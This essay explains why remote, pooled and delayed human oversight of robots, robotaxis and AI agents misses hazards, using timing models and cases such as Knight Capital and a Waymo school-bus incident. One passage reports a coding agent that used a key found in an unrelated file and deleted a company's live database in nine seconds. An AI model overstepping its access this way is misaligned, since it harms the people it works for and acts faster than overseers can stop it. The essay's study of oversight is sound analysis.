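# Remote, pooled, inconsistent and delayed human oversight of autonomous systems: why it misses hazards and when it works

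## What it means to supervise a system on the loop

Human oversight of an autonomous system means noticing when the system goes wrong and correcting or stopping it. The person responsible for this, the overseer, used to stand next to the machine. Companies that run robotaxis, warehouse robots or AI coding agents now often seat the overseer far away, assign a few overseers to many machines, or give overseers records of what the machines have already done.

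*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a safety operator responsible for a fleet of warehouse robots. The robots steer and pick items by themselves, whether or not she is watching. She sits at a dashboard with camera feeds and figures for the whole fleet, and steps in when she judges it necessary. She cannot hear a wheel bearing grind three aisles away. If no camera covers that aisle and the fleet figures look normal, she cannot tell that a robot there has begun to clip the shelving.

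### In, on and over the loop

Engineers call a machine's repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting a loop, and writers on automation use different prepositions to describe how people relate to it. A human in the loop must contribute or approve before the system can act. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. A human over the loop sets goals and reviews overall results but leaves individual actions to the system.

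Baum and Laux think the prepositions "in" and "on" hide the important difference, so they propose a causal test of whether the process can still produce its output without the person. If it cannot, the person was in the loop, and her role was "constitutive". If the output appears by default and the person could only have prevented, changed or overridden it, she was on the loop, and her role was "corrective".

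They apply the test to a well-known scale of automation that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. Most of the trouble with on-the-loop oversight starts when the overseer is slow or absent, because a level 6 system then lets the hazard through, whereas a level 5 system would wait for approval.

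A person who must approve every decision counts as in the loop even if they click "approve" out of habit, and Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. One machine can also combine several kinds of oversight. In their example, an autonomous car needs confirmation before it changes lanes (in the loop), chooses its own route unless someone overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. A person can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

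Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop work by timing into live monitoring, periodic review of logs, and setting limits in advance. Someone who reviews logs or sets limits can change what the system does later but cannot intervene in the decision it is making now. This is roughly what others mean by "over the loop", a term Baum and Laux do not use. A slow review can still come in time if the decisions wait for it, as when a bank holds a day's automated decisions until a reviewer has gone through the batch.

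Deployers have a practical reason to move people away from approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once AI agents carry out long chains of them, and it recommends a mix of approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review. Each kind of oversight misses some hazards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value that the agent later passes to one of its tools.

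A second distinction is between oversight and control. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) treat control as operational, meaning that people build it in before the system runs or exercise it during the run to prevent failures. Their example is a fuel injector pump, which works too quickly for anyone to watch, so engineers fix its limits in advance. Oversight comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it detects failures, remedies them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. They class an alarm that summons a person to an anomaly as preventive oversight, but add that it prevents nothing unless the person who answers has some control to use. Baum and Laux draw the boundary differently, counting people as overseers only if they are in a position to intervene. In the warehouse, the operator's watching is oversight, while control comes from her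 stop button, without which she could only report what she saw.

### From remote manipulators to AI agents

Before the term "on the loop" was in use, Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, described the arrangement as supervisory control. People program a computer from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop with the machine. This suited remote work because the fast feedback stayed at the machine, so a slow link delayed instructions and reports without making the machine unstable. One supervisor could also direct several machines.

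*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined how supervising automation affects the supervisor. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. Operators are usually left to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

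Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may overcorrect and make the plant oscillate around its target. Taking over also requires an up-to-date understanding of the plant's state, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator suddenly called in by an alarm has to act on very little information, and needs more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong.

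Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of attention, wrote that even a motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Alarms can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to recover. The worst problem is that designers install the computer because it decides faster and weighs more variables than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this task impossible. In real time, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

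She based her argument on other people's studies, and she did not conclude that operators were useless. She recommended hands-on practice or simulators, automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds. She also suspected that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, would need the most spending on operator training.

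Human-factors researchers call the resulting loss of performance the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have been watching a system run itself are ill-prepared to take over when it fails, because they have lost practice and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same problem in people who supervise AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks in many steps. The agents generate plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can review them. Users approve so many prompts that they stop reading them, and developers become less familiar with the code they are supposed to check. The evidence on agents is still early, and some of it consists of developers' own accounts, but it fits what Bainbridge described in process plants.

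In 2012 the US Department of Defense made on-the-loop supervision a formal category. Its directive allowed "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems" to select and engage targets other than people, in local defense of manned bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that directive and renamed the category "operator-supervised". It exempts such defensive uses against equipment from the senior review that most autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding, and it extends the exemption to weapons located away from the base they defend. Under the definition that DefenseScoop (2023) quoted, operators can override these weapons, but the weapons need no further operator input once active. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published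 before the update, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy, although many people assume that the Pentagon requires one. The exemption covers the attacks that leave an operator the least time to veto a single shot, so the override is more useful for switching off a weapon that keeps firing at the wrong targets.

### Five things that must all happen

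An overseer on the loop stops a hazard only if five things happen. Take the robot that has begun to clip the shelving.

1. Evidence of the event reaches a person. A camera, sensor or alarm has to pick up the collisions and pass them to someone.
2. The person notices it among everything else on the screen.
3. The person understands it. She has to read the jolts as a steering fault and not as a badly stacked shelf.
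4. The person acts in time. The limit is the time to harm, which runs from the first detectable sign of the hazard to damage that nobody can undo.
5. The action takes effect. The stop command has to arrive, the robot has to obey it, and stopping has to be the right remedy.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly the same preconditions: available information, detection, correct interpretation, an overseer able to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. Being able to act requires authority and willingness as well as skill. Gates depend on these preconditions too. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) states that a human in the loop does not provide meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change.

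The last step, changing the system's behavior, is easy to forget. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five logged conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behavior. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students, so the team used it to update the assistant only once in three months. The tutors could notice and understand a bad answer without knowing whether their comments changed anything. A redesigned interface made the work more stimulating but did not remove that doubt.

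Now suppose each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The catch rate, meaning the share of hazards that the overseer stops in time, is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Five steps that each succeed about 90% of the time together miss about two hazards in five. Catching 90% of hazards would require each step to succeed about 98% of the time.

However, the steps are seldom independent. The catch rate is always a product of conditional chances: the chance that evidence arrives, times the chance that the overseer notices it given that it arrived, and so on down the list. It cannot be calculated from the average success rate of each step alone. If each step succeeds 90% of the time on average, the catch rate can be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail on the same hazard, to 90%, if they all fail on the same hazards.

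Shared causes make the steps more likely to fail together. A tired overseer notices less, understands less and acts more slowly. Suppose four hazards in five occur in good conditions, where each step succeeds 98% of the time, and the fifth occurs on a bad night, when each succeeds 58% of the time. Every step still averages 90%. The overall catch rate is about 74%, higher than the 59% expected if the steps failed independently, but on bad nights it is under 7%. An operator who sees only the average would not know about this drop.

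The order of the steps also matters, because an overseer who notices a fault late has less time to think and act. A drill that begins by pointing out the fault will therefore overstate how often she would have stopped it. Passi and Singh (2026) argue similarly in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button on an AI agent does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

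### Six ways to damage the chain

Each common departure from close, continuous, expert supervision weakens some steps of the chain more than others, and several weaken the same step.

| Defect | Meaning | Steps it damages most |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | The overseer is far away and knows the system only through sensors and a communication link | Evidence reaching a person; understanding |
| Pooled | One team of overseers serves many systems | Noticing; acting in time, since a call may have to wait |
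| Aggregated | The overseer sees totals, averages or summaries instead of single events | Evidence reaching a person |
| Inconsistent | Coverage comes and goes, or overseers judge the same event differently | Evidence reaching a person; understanding |
| Delayed | The overseer learns of the event, or responds to it, long after it began | Acting in time |
| Nontechnical | The overseer lacks the technical knowledge to recognize the hazard | Understanding |

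These defects often occur together. The statistics tutors reviewed only a sample of the conversations, using logs, after the fact. That may be tolerable for a study aid, since a student can unlearn a bad explanation, but it would not be for an agent that sends emails to outsiders, moves money or alters a live database. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that review after the fact is not enough by itself where such irreversible actions would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

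### Weaker than what?

Whether remote or pooled oversight "weakens safety" depends on what it is compared with. Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which implies some alternative in which the harm was greater.

If 100 hazards would each injure someone unless somebody acted, there would be 100 injuries without oversight. A remote team that caught 59 of the hazards would reduce the total to 41, while attendants beside every machine who caught 85 would reduce it to 15. The remote team is much worse than the attendants but much better than nothing, so people who disagree about it may be using different baselines. The total should also include harm that the overseers cause. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can introduce its own errors and biases. If the remote team's mistaken interventions injured five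 more people, its total would be 46.

Both baselines, close supervision and no oversight, need careful definition. An attendant who has stopped paying attention may catch fewer hazards than a good remote team, so close supervision should be judged by what it achieves in practice. No oversight is hard to define because a company may let a machine drive faster, or an agent spend more money, when someone is watching. Without that person, the company might well have restricted the system more, in which case the fair comparison is with the more restricted system.

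## Comparing the overseer's delay with the time to harm

Acting in time is the only one of the chain's five steps that a planner can check on paper before anyone switches the system on. The planner lists the system's hazards and estimates the time to harm for each, counting from the first detectable sign. The response delay runs from that same sign to an effective intervention. An overseer can prevent a harm only if her response delay is shorter than the time to harm; otherwise she can at best limit the damage.

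### Adding up the delay

Suppose the warehouse robot has begun to clip the shelving, and the dashboard flags it after the third jolt, 20 seconds after the first. The signal reaches the operator one second later, but she is busy with another robot for 90 seconds. She then needs 40 seconds to work out from the camera what the first robot is hitting and 10 seconds to decide to stop it. Sending the command and braking the robot take another 4 seconds.

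20 (detection) + 1 (transmission) + 90 (waiting) + 40 (understanding) + 10 (decision) + 4 (execution) = 165 seconds

If the shelf takes 20 minutes to collapse after the first jolt, the overseer has plenty of time to act. She is less likely to act in time on some other hazards in the same building. All figures are invented for illustration.

| Hazard | Time to harm | Response delay | Can she prevent it? |
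|---|---|---|---|
| Robot clips the shelving | 20 minutes | 165 seconds | Yes |
| Battery overheats; an alarm sounds within 5 seconds | 3 minutes | 150 seconds | Only just |
| Robot turns toward a worker on foot | 2 seconds | 165 seconds | No |
| Robot files wrong stock counts, and the first wrong order leaves the building | 4 hours | 8 hours | No |

The overseer can't help the worker on foot in time, even if she is idle and the alarm is instant, because the remaining steps still take 55 seconds. She has 30 seconds to spare with the battery, but none if the other robot occupies her for two minutes instead of a minute and a half. The wrong stock counts cause harm most slowly, yet she misses them because nobody compares the counts with the shelves until the end of the shift.

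Waiting accounts for more than half of the 165 seconds, and the length of the wait depends on how many systems share a team. Latency, a common concern with robotaxis, accounts for one second.

To be cautious, the comparison should use the shortest plausible time to harm and a slow response time, such as one that only one in twenty responses exceeds. Timing whole responses is better than adding up the slow cases of each step, because an operator who is slow at one step may be quick at the next.

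The planner can also look for an earlier sign. If a microphone could pick up the worn wheel bearing an hour before the first collision, the operator would gain an hour without having to respond faster.

### How long people take to resume control

Researchers have measured part of this delay in cars that drive themselves but need the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was counted from the car's request, or from the critical event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times, for different groups and conditions, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

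Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. In a few studies, they took over 1.41 seconds sooner when alerted by a sound or a vibration than by a purely visual request.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when the experimenters gave them more time. The slowest average in the collection came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A long takeover time may therefore mean that the driver saw no need to hurry, and Zhang and colleagues called for research that separates the ability to take over from the motivation to do so. For planners, relaxed drills are a poor guide to how quickly operators respond in emergencies. Urgent drills can mislead them too, because an operator who does not recognize a real emergency will respond at the relaxed pace.

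The average delay can also be much shorter than the delay of the slowest drivers. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 9, the average is 2.7 seconds, close to the figure in the meta-analysis. A car that gives 4 seconds' warning allows more time than the average driver needs, but one driver in ten will still be too late. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, call the time left after the takeover the "takeover buffer" and recommend keeping it small but positive. Drivers with too little time tend to overreact, and those who get a request very early may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

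Even a timely takeover may be ineffective. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal press of more than 10%. The driver still has to complete the maneuver after that, so takeover times are best read as a lower limit on the response delay. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) points out that a fast first input can begin a badly coordinated maneuver.

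Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators. *Autonomous Vehicles* reports that on real roads in California, test drivers for Google and Mercedes-Benz took over in an average of 0.83 and 0.84 seconds after an alert that the technology had failed. Those times exclude how long the drivers took to perceive a problem. Some Mercedes-Benz takeovers must have been much slower, even with test drivers at the wheel, because the standard deviation was 0.90 seconds, larger than the average.

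Remote drivers have to work out what is happening on the road from a screen. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) describes a trial in which they oversaw a 40-tonne driverless truck in north-east England over a 5G link. When they had to intervene, a reading task slowed their reactions by 5.3 seconds on average and their decisions by 4.2 seconds. At 20 miles per hour, a truck covers about 47 meters in 5.3 seconds. The researchers compared distracted remote drivers with attentive ones, so these figures measure the delay caused by distraction, not by working remotely.

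More warning helps remote drivers most when the scene is complicated. Reisinger (2025), in *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, found this with 47 people in simulated city traffic. Adding sensor data to the video also helped.

*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of remote operation, criticizes the assumption that remote operators can easily replace safety staff inside the vehicle. Slow or unreliable links and divided attention make remote operators less able to intervene in time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) cites earlier research indicating that taking over a fast-moving vehicle remotely within seconds would be unsafe. This limits remote takeover to vehicles that are traveling below 10 miles per hour or have already pulled over. Slowing or stopping the vehicle first gives the remote driver more time before a collision, and is easier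 than getting the driver to react faster.

### Harm that grows while people work

Some harm builds up gradually, so there is no single deadline for stopping it. Suppose an AI agent that maintains customer records starts to write 5 wrong ones a minute. An overseer who stops it after ten minutes has 50 records to repair, and one who stops it after eight hours has 2,400. At three minutes per repair, that is two and a half hours of work for the first overseer and three 40-hour weeks for the second. If someone checks only every eight hours and the fault is equally likely to start at any moment, an average of 1,200 records will be wrong by the next check.

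For this kind of hazard, the planner decides how much damage is tolerable and divides it by the rate of damage. If an agent produces five wrong records a minute, a company that can tolerate 100 has to stop it within 20 minutes.

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because its automated system traded out of control for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed that morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

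Knight had installed new code on its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function, "Power Peg", which the new orders happened to switch on. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, so the server kept sending orders after that point. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades.

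The first detectable sign came well before the losses. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The limit was $2 million, and nothing stopped the trading when the account passed it. On average that morning, Knight's unwanted positions grew by $2 million in less than a second.

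The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. While the router kept trading, its technology team searched for the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

After the market opened, Knight detected the problem quickly but spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it and decide what to do. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so disconnecting the router before diagnosing the problem could have saved a lot of money. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system and no automatic limit on its orders.

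### Corrections that come too late

Knight's technologists made things worse because they had misread the fault. An overseer who reads the situation correctly can also make things worse if her information is old.

Suppose a packing station in the warehouse has held 10 pallets too many for some time. The operator sees stock figures that are an hour old. She moves pallets out or in at a rate proportional to the surplus or shortage on her screen. As an equation:

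dx/dt = −K x(t − d)

Here x is the surplus, which is negative when the station is short, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The delay is d, so x(t − d) is the old figure on her screen. K is the strength of her correction. With K = 1 per hour, she responds to a surplus of 10 pallets by removing 10 an hour, and with K = 2 per hour she removes 20 an hour. The surplus or shortage dies out only if K × d is below π/2 (about 1.57).

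With K = 1 and a delay of one hour, the product is 1, below the limit. The surplus is gone after an hour, but her screen does not show this for another hour. Until then she keeps removing pallets, more slowly as the figures fall, and leaves the station 5 short. Her next correction overshoots to a surplus of about 2.4. Each swing is about half the size of the last, so the station settles at its target.

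With K = 2, the product is 2, which is above the limit. The surplus is gone in half an hour, but by the time her screen shows this, the station is 15 pallets short. It then swings to a surplus of about 21, then a shortage of about 29. Although she is working twice as hard, each swing takes the station further from its target than the last.

At exactly π/2, the delay equals a quarter of a full swing. The surplus then follows cos(Kt), which satisfies the equation and keeps swinging by the same amount.

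The operator can get back under the limit by shortening the delay or correcting more gently. With K = 2 per hour, she needs figures less than 47 minutes old. With figures an hour old, any K up to about 0.37 per hour removes the surplus without overshooting. She can also keep count of the pallets she has already moved, which the equation assumes she does not do. Bainbridge's out-of-practice plant operators, who overcorrected and made the plant oscillate, had lost this kind of skill.

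The result applies to repeated adjustments, such as changing prices, staffing or an agent's spending limit based on last week's figures. A single command to stop cannot cause oscillation, but it can still come too late.

### A database gone in nine seconds

AI agents can do damage faster than anyone can read what they are doing. On April 24, 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and customer records for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relates the founder's account. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It used a digital key it found in an unrelated file to delete a block of cloud storage, apparently to fix the problem, but that storage held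 the live database.

To prevent this, someone at PocketOS would have had nine seconds to notice the command, realize that it affected the live database and block it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

The founder said that the backups were gone too. Railway, which hosted the database, recovered the data. Abdelwahab gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway has an interest in that version, but it also confirmed to Live Science that it had restored the data. The loss of the database was therefore temporary, but some of the other harm was not, since rental firms had been unable to find the records of customers who arrived to collect their cars.

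Abdelwahab also explained that customers who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent had used a programming interface that deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface. For the stored data, this lengthens the time to harm from nine seconds to two days without requiring anyone to react faster. It does not prevent the outage, because the database is still unavailable until someone restores it.

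### Watching live or reviewing afterwards

A company that has two days to undo a deletion can review its agents' actions afterwards. Researchers call this asynchronous oversight, as opposed to synchronous oversight, in which someone monitors the agents live and can step in immediately. Faas and colleagues discuss both in their three-month study of the statistics tutors.

Live monitoring would have been impractical because the assistant had 2,493 interactions with students, too many for anyone to review meaningfully as they happened. Eight tutors who each read the required five conversations a week would get through 480 in twelve weeks. The logs let the tutors skip most conversations, and a filter the researchers added in the ninth week let them choose which to read. The tutors liked the filter because it helped them find more stimulating conversations, which are not necessarily the riskiest.

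Reviewing logs also relieved the tutors of time pressure, but it did not solve the attention problem that Bainbridge saw in live monitoring. They had plenty to read, but it was repetitive, and they called it "tiring" and "boring".

Reviewing afterwards led to a long response delay. The assistant was updated only once, in the ninth week, so a fault that a tutor reported in the first week could go on affecting students for about eight more. A new messaging feature shortened part of this delay by letting tutors write to a student directly and clear up a misunderstanding at once, though the assistant might go on causing the same misunderstanding in other students.

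Faas and colleagues observed only the review of logs, so their comparison with live monitoring relies on other research and their own reasoning. They studied how the tutors experienced the work and did not measure how many bad answers the tutors caught.

The best argument for delayed review is that it allows better judgment. A reviewer can read a whole conversation before judging any part of it. She can also consult others, as one tutor did by saving difficult conversations to discuss with teaching assistants or other tutors. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as the capacity to make "informed choices within adequate timeframes". An overseer with four seconds to veto an action may meet the deadline without being informed. A reviewer the next morning can be much better informed, and her choice is still in time if she can undo the harm.

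Delayed review is therefore suitable when people can still reverse the harm without too much loss or effort by the time the reviewer gets to it, as with a bad change to a test copy of a program.

The planner should compare the time allowed for undoing an action with the slowest review. Suppose a company checks its agents' deletions every 24 hours, and the check and repair together take up to 7 hours. In the worst case, a deletion is undone after 31 hours, well within the 48 hours that Railway allows. But if the reviewers work only on weekdays, a deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday becomes permanent at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before they return at 9 a.m. on Monday. The company then needs someone to check on Saturdays, or a longer period for undoing deletions.

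## Giving a distant overseer enough information

An overseer with plenty of time can still make the wrong decision if she cannot see what she is deciding about. The warehouse operator had 20 minutes before the shelf would collapse, but that time would help her only if a camera showed the robot hitting the shelf. How much an overseer needs to see depends on her job.

### Driving, assisting and monitoring

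Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle from a distance. A remote driver needs a wide, current view of the road, the vehicle's speed, and an uninterrupted link for her commands, because the vehicle depends on her at every moment.

In remote assistance, a person gives advice or information to a driverless vehicle, which keeps driving itself. The assistant needs enough detail to answer one question and some idea of what led up to it. Their information can be a few seconds old if the vehicle stays stopped in the meantime.

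Remote monitoring means watching vehicles for problems they have not reported. A vehicle that has misinterpreted the road may report no problem, so the person monitoring it needs evidence that does not depend on the vehicle's own assessment, such as raw video.

Companies combine these jobs in different ways. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent questions about remote staff to seven companies that run driverless vehicles, and he published their replies. Aurora's staff can advise its trucks but cannot steer them, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. At Motional and May Mobility, staff mostly approve a plan that the car proposes or suggest another. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet and answer its requests. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to its reply to Markey, an operator can take control only when the car is moving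 at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

Phil Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that companies draw the line between driving and assisting in the wrong place. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he argues that the line should depend on whether the remote person's decision can hurt someone, even if she has no steering wheel. Remote assistants may have to read a traffic signal, decide whether a vague shape is a person, or judge whether a car can safely move after a crash. On that view, an assistant who only clicks "yes" or "no" needs to see as much as a driver would want to see before making the same decision.

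### What distance does to the picture

The warehouse operator at her dashboard cannot feel the floor shake or walk around a shelf to see behind it. Video compression can blur a small light or a hand signal, and a frozen picture of an empty aisle looks the same as a live one. Remote drivers also cannot feel the road or the first slip of a tire.

An overseer who joins only when the machine sends a help request also lacks context, because they have not seen the previous minute, in which children may have walked toward a bus stop. Koopman warns that remote assistants who get a request at short notice may not have time to build situation awareness.

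Of these problems, delay has been studied the longest. In the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan had people at MIT operate a mechanical hand while seeing the results up to about three seconds late. People who kept correcting a movement before they could see its effect tended to overshoot. Participants settled on a strategy later called "move and wait", in which they made a small movement, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one. This kept them accurate but slowed them down. With a three-second delay, a task that takes ten separate movements needs at least 30 seconds of waiting.

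Move and wait works as long as nothing else changes during the wait, which is true for a block on a laboratory bench but not for a car in traffic. If the video takes a quarter of a second to reach a remote driver and her command takes another quarter to return, a car at 35 miles per hour travels nearly 8 meters during those delays, plus the distance it covers while she reacts. If she steers continuously, she is acting on old information, like the warehouse operator who kept moving pallets according to old stock figures, and sharp corrections can make the car swing.

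Motional told Markey that its cars typically get remote help while they are stationary or moving very slowly, which avoids most of this problem.

### How much latency matters

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the latencies the companies reported in their letters and later correspondence. The figures are one-way, in milliseconds. A dash means the comparison has no figure.

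| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's staff cite a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. Motional's agents do not steer, so the 300-millisecond figure does not show that Motional's link is unsafe.

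Senator Markey's office and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, disagree about whether it matters that some of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Waymo told Markey that physical distance matters much less than the route data take through the network, and that its two US centers have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's staff replied that Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher for agents abroad than for agents in the US.

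Both statements are correct, but the difference in delay is a tenth of a second each way. A car at 35 miles per hour covers about 1.6 meters in that time. That would matter to a remote driver, but Waymo's agents answer questions instead of driving, and the company puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". If an exchange took five seconds, moving the agent from Michigan to Manila would add about 4%. Reading the scene and choosing an answer take most of the time.

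Waymo's figures are medians, though, so half of its messages take longer. The slowest messages matter more for safety, and Markey had also asked for worst-case figures. Several companies told him their vehicles pull over if the link fails or becomes too slow. His staff point out that this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without help.

### How Waymo's cars get help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines.

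When a Waymo car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, which Waymo's system assigns to a free agent certified for that type of request. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, or draw a path around an obstacle. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that the car settles the vast majority of its questions before the agent replies. After answering, the agent returns to the pool and takes a request from another car.

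Agents watch a car only after it requests help. The first of the five steps an overseer needs to stop a hazard, getting evidence to a person, therefore depends on the car detecting its own problem. An agent could not catch an error the car has not detected, however good her screen and connection.

Markey's staff also criticized the agents' qualifications. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies that used agents abroad or had a substantial share of agents without a US driver's license. A few of Motional's staff also lack one because of physical disabilities. Waymo's agents in the Philippines must hold a local license, but Markey's staff objected that road rules differ between countries. Waymo replied that it trains them on the rules where its cars drive and recertifies all agents every six months. It leaves collisions and other complex events to a team based entirely in the US.

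### Whether the car can reject bad advice

All seven companies told Markey that a mistake by a remote assistant would not endanger anyone, because the vehicle stays in control and can ignore bad advice. Zoox said that if an agent's video were out of date, the car would not follow guidance that conflicted with what was in front of it. Waymo gave an example in which an agent suggested a path and the car did not proceed because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path.

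This works well for hazards that the car can detect by itself. The car's sensors detected the cyclist, so the software had a reason to overrule the agent. But a car often requests help because its sensors and software cannot resolve something. If it cannot determine whether a light is red, it has little to check the agent's answer against.

In January 2024 a Waymo car drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. Koopman writes that a moped rider coming from the side with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. Nobody reported an injury.

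Waymo says that its cars also request help as an extra precaution when they could confidently proceed alone. In those cases the car can compare the answer with its own assessment, so its ability to reject advice protects people best when the car least needs the advice.

Koopman also objects that if the computer is always responsible, as the companies maintain, an assistant whose advice causes a crash is not accountable for it. He would hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its computer accepts bad advice, and he advises against blaming the assistant.

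### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses video from that morning to describe what happened next.

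1. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time eastbound, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
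6. The Waymo car set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt. Up to the fifth step, the machine had done better than the human drivers around it. It had stopped where the law required and sent a query about the right thing, but a person then gave it a false answer.

Markey's staff asked whether the agent had a US license and whether high latency had given the agent an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so an overseas location does not explain the error. The NTSB's account does not mention latency, which also seems an unlikely explanation. The car had been stopped in front of the bus while at least three vehicles went by, and the bus's arms were still out when the car left, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown the bus with its arms out.

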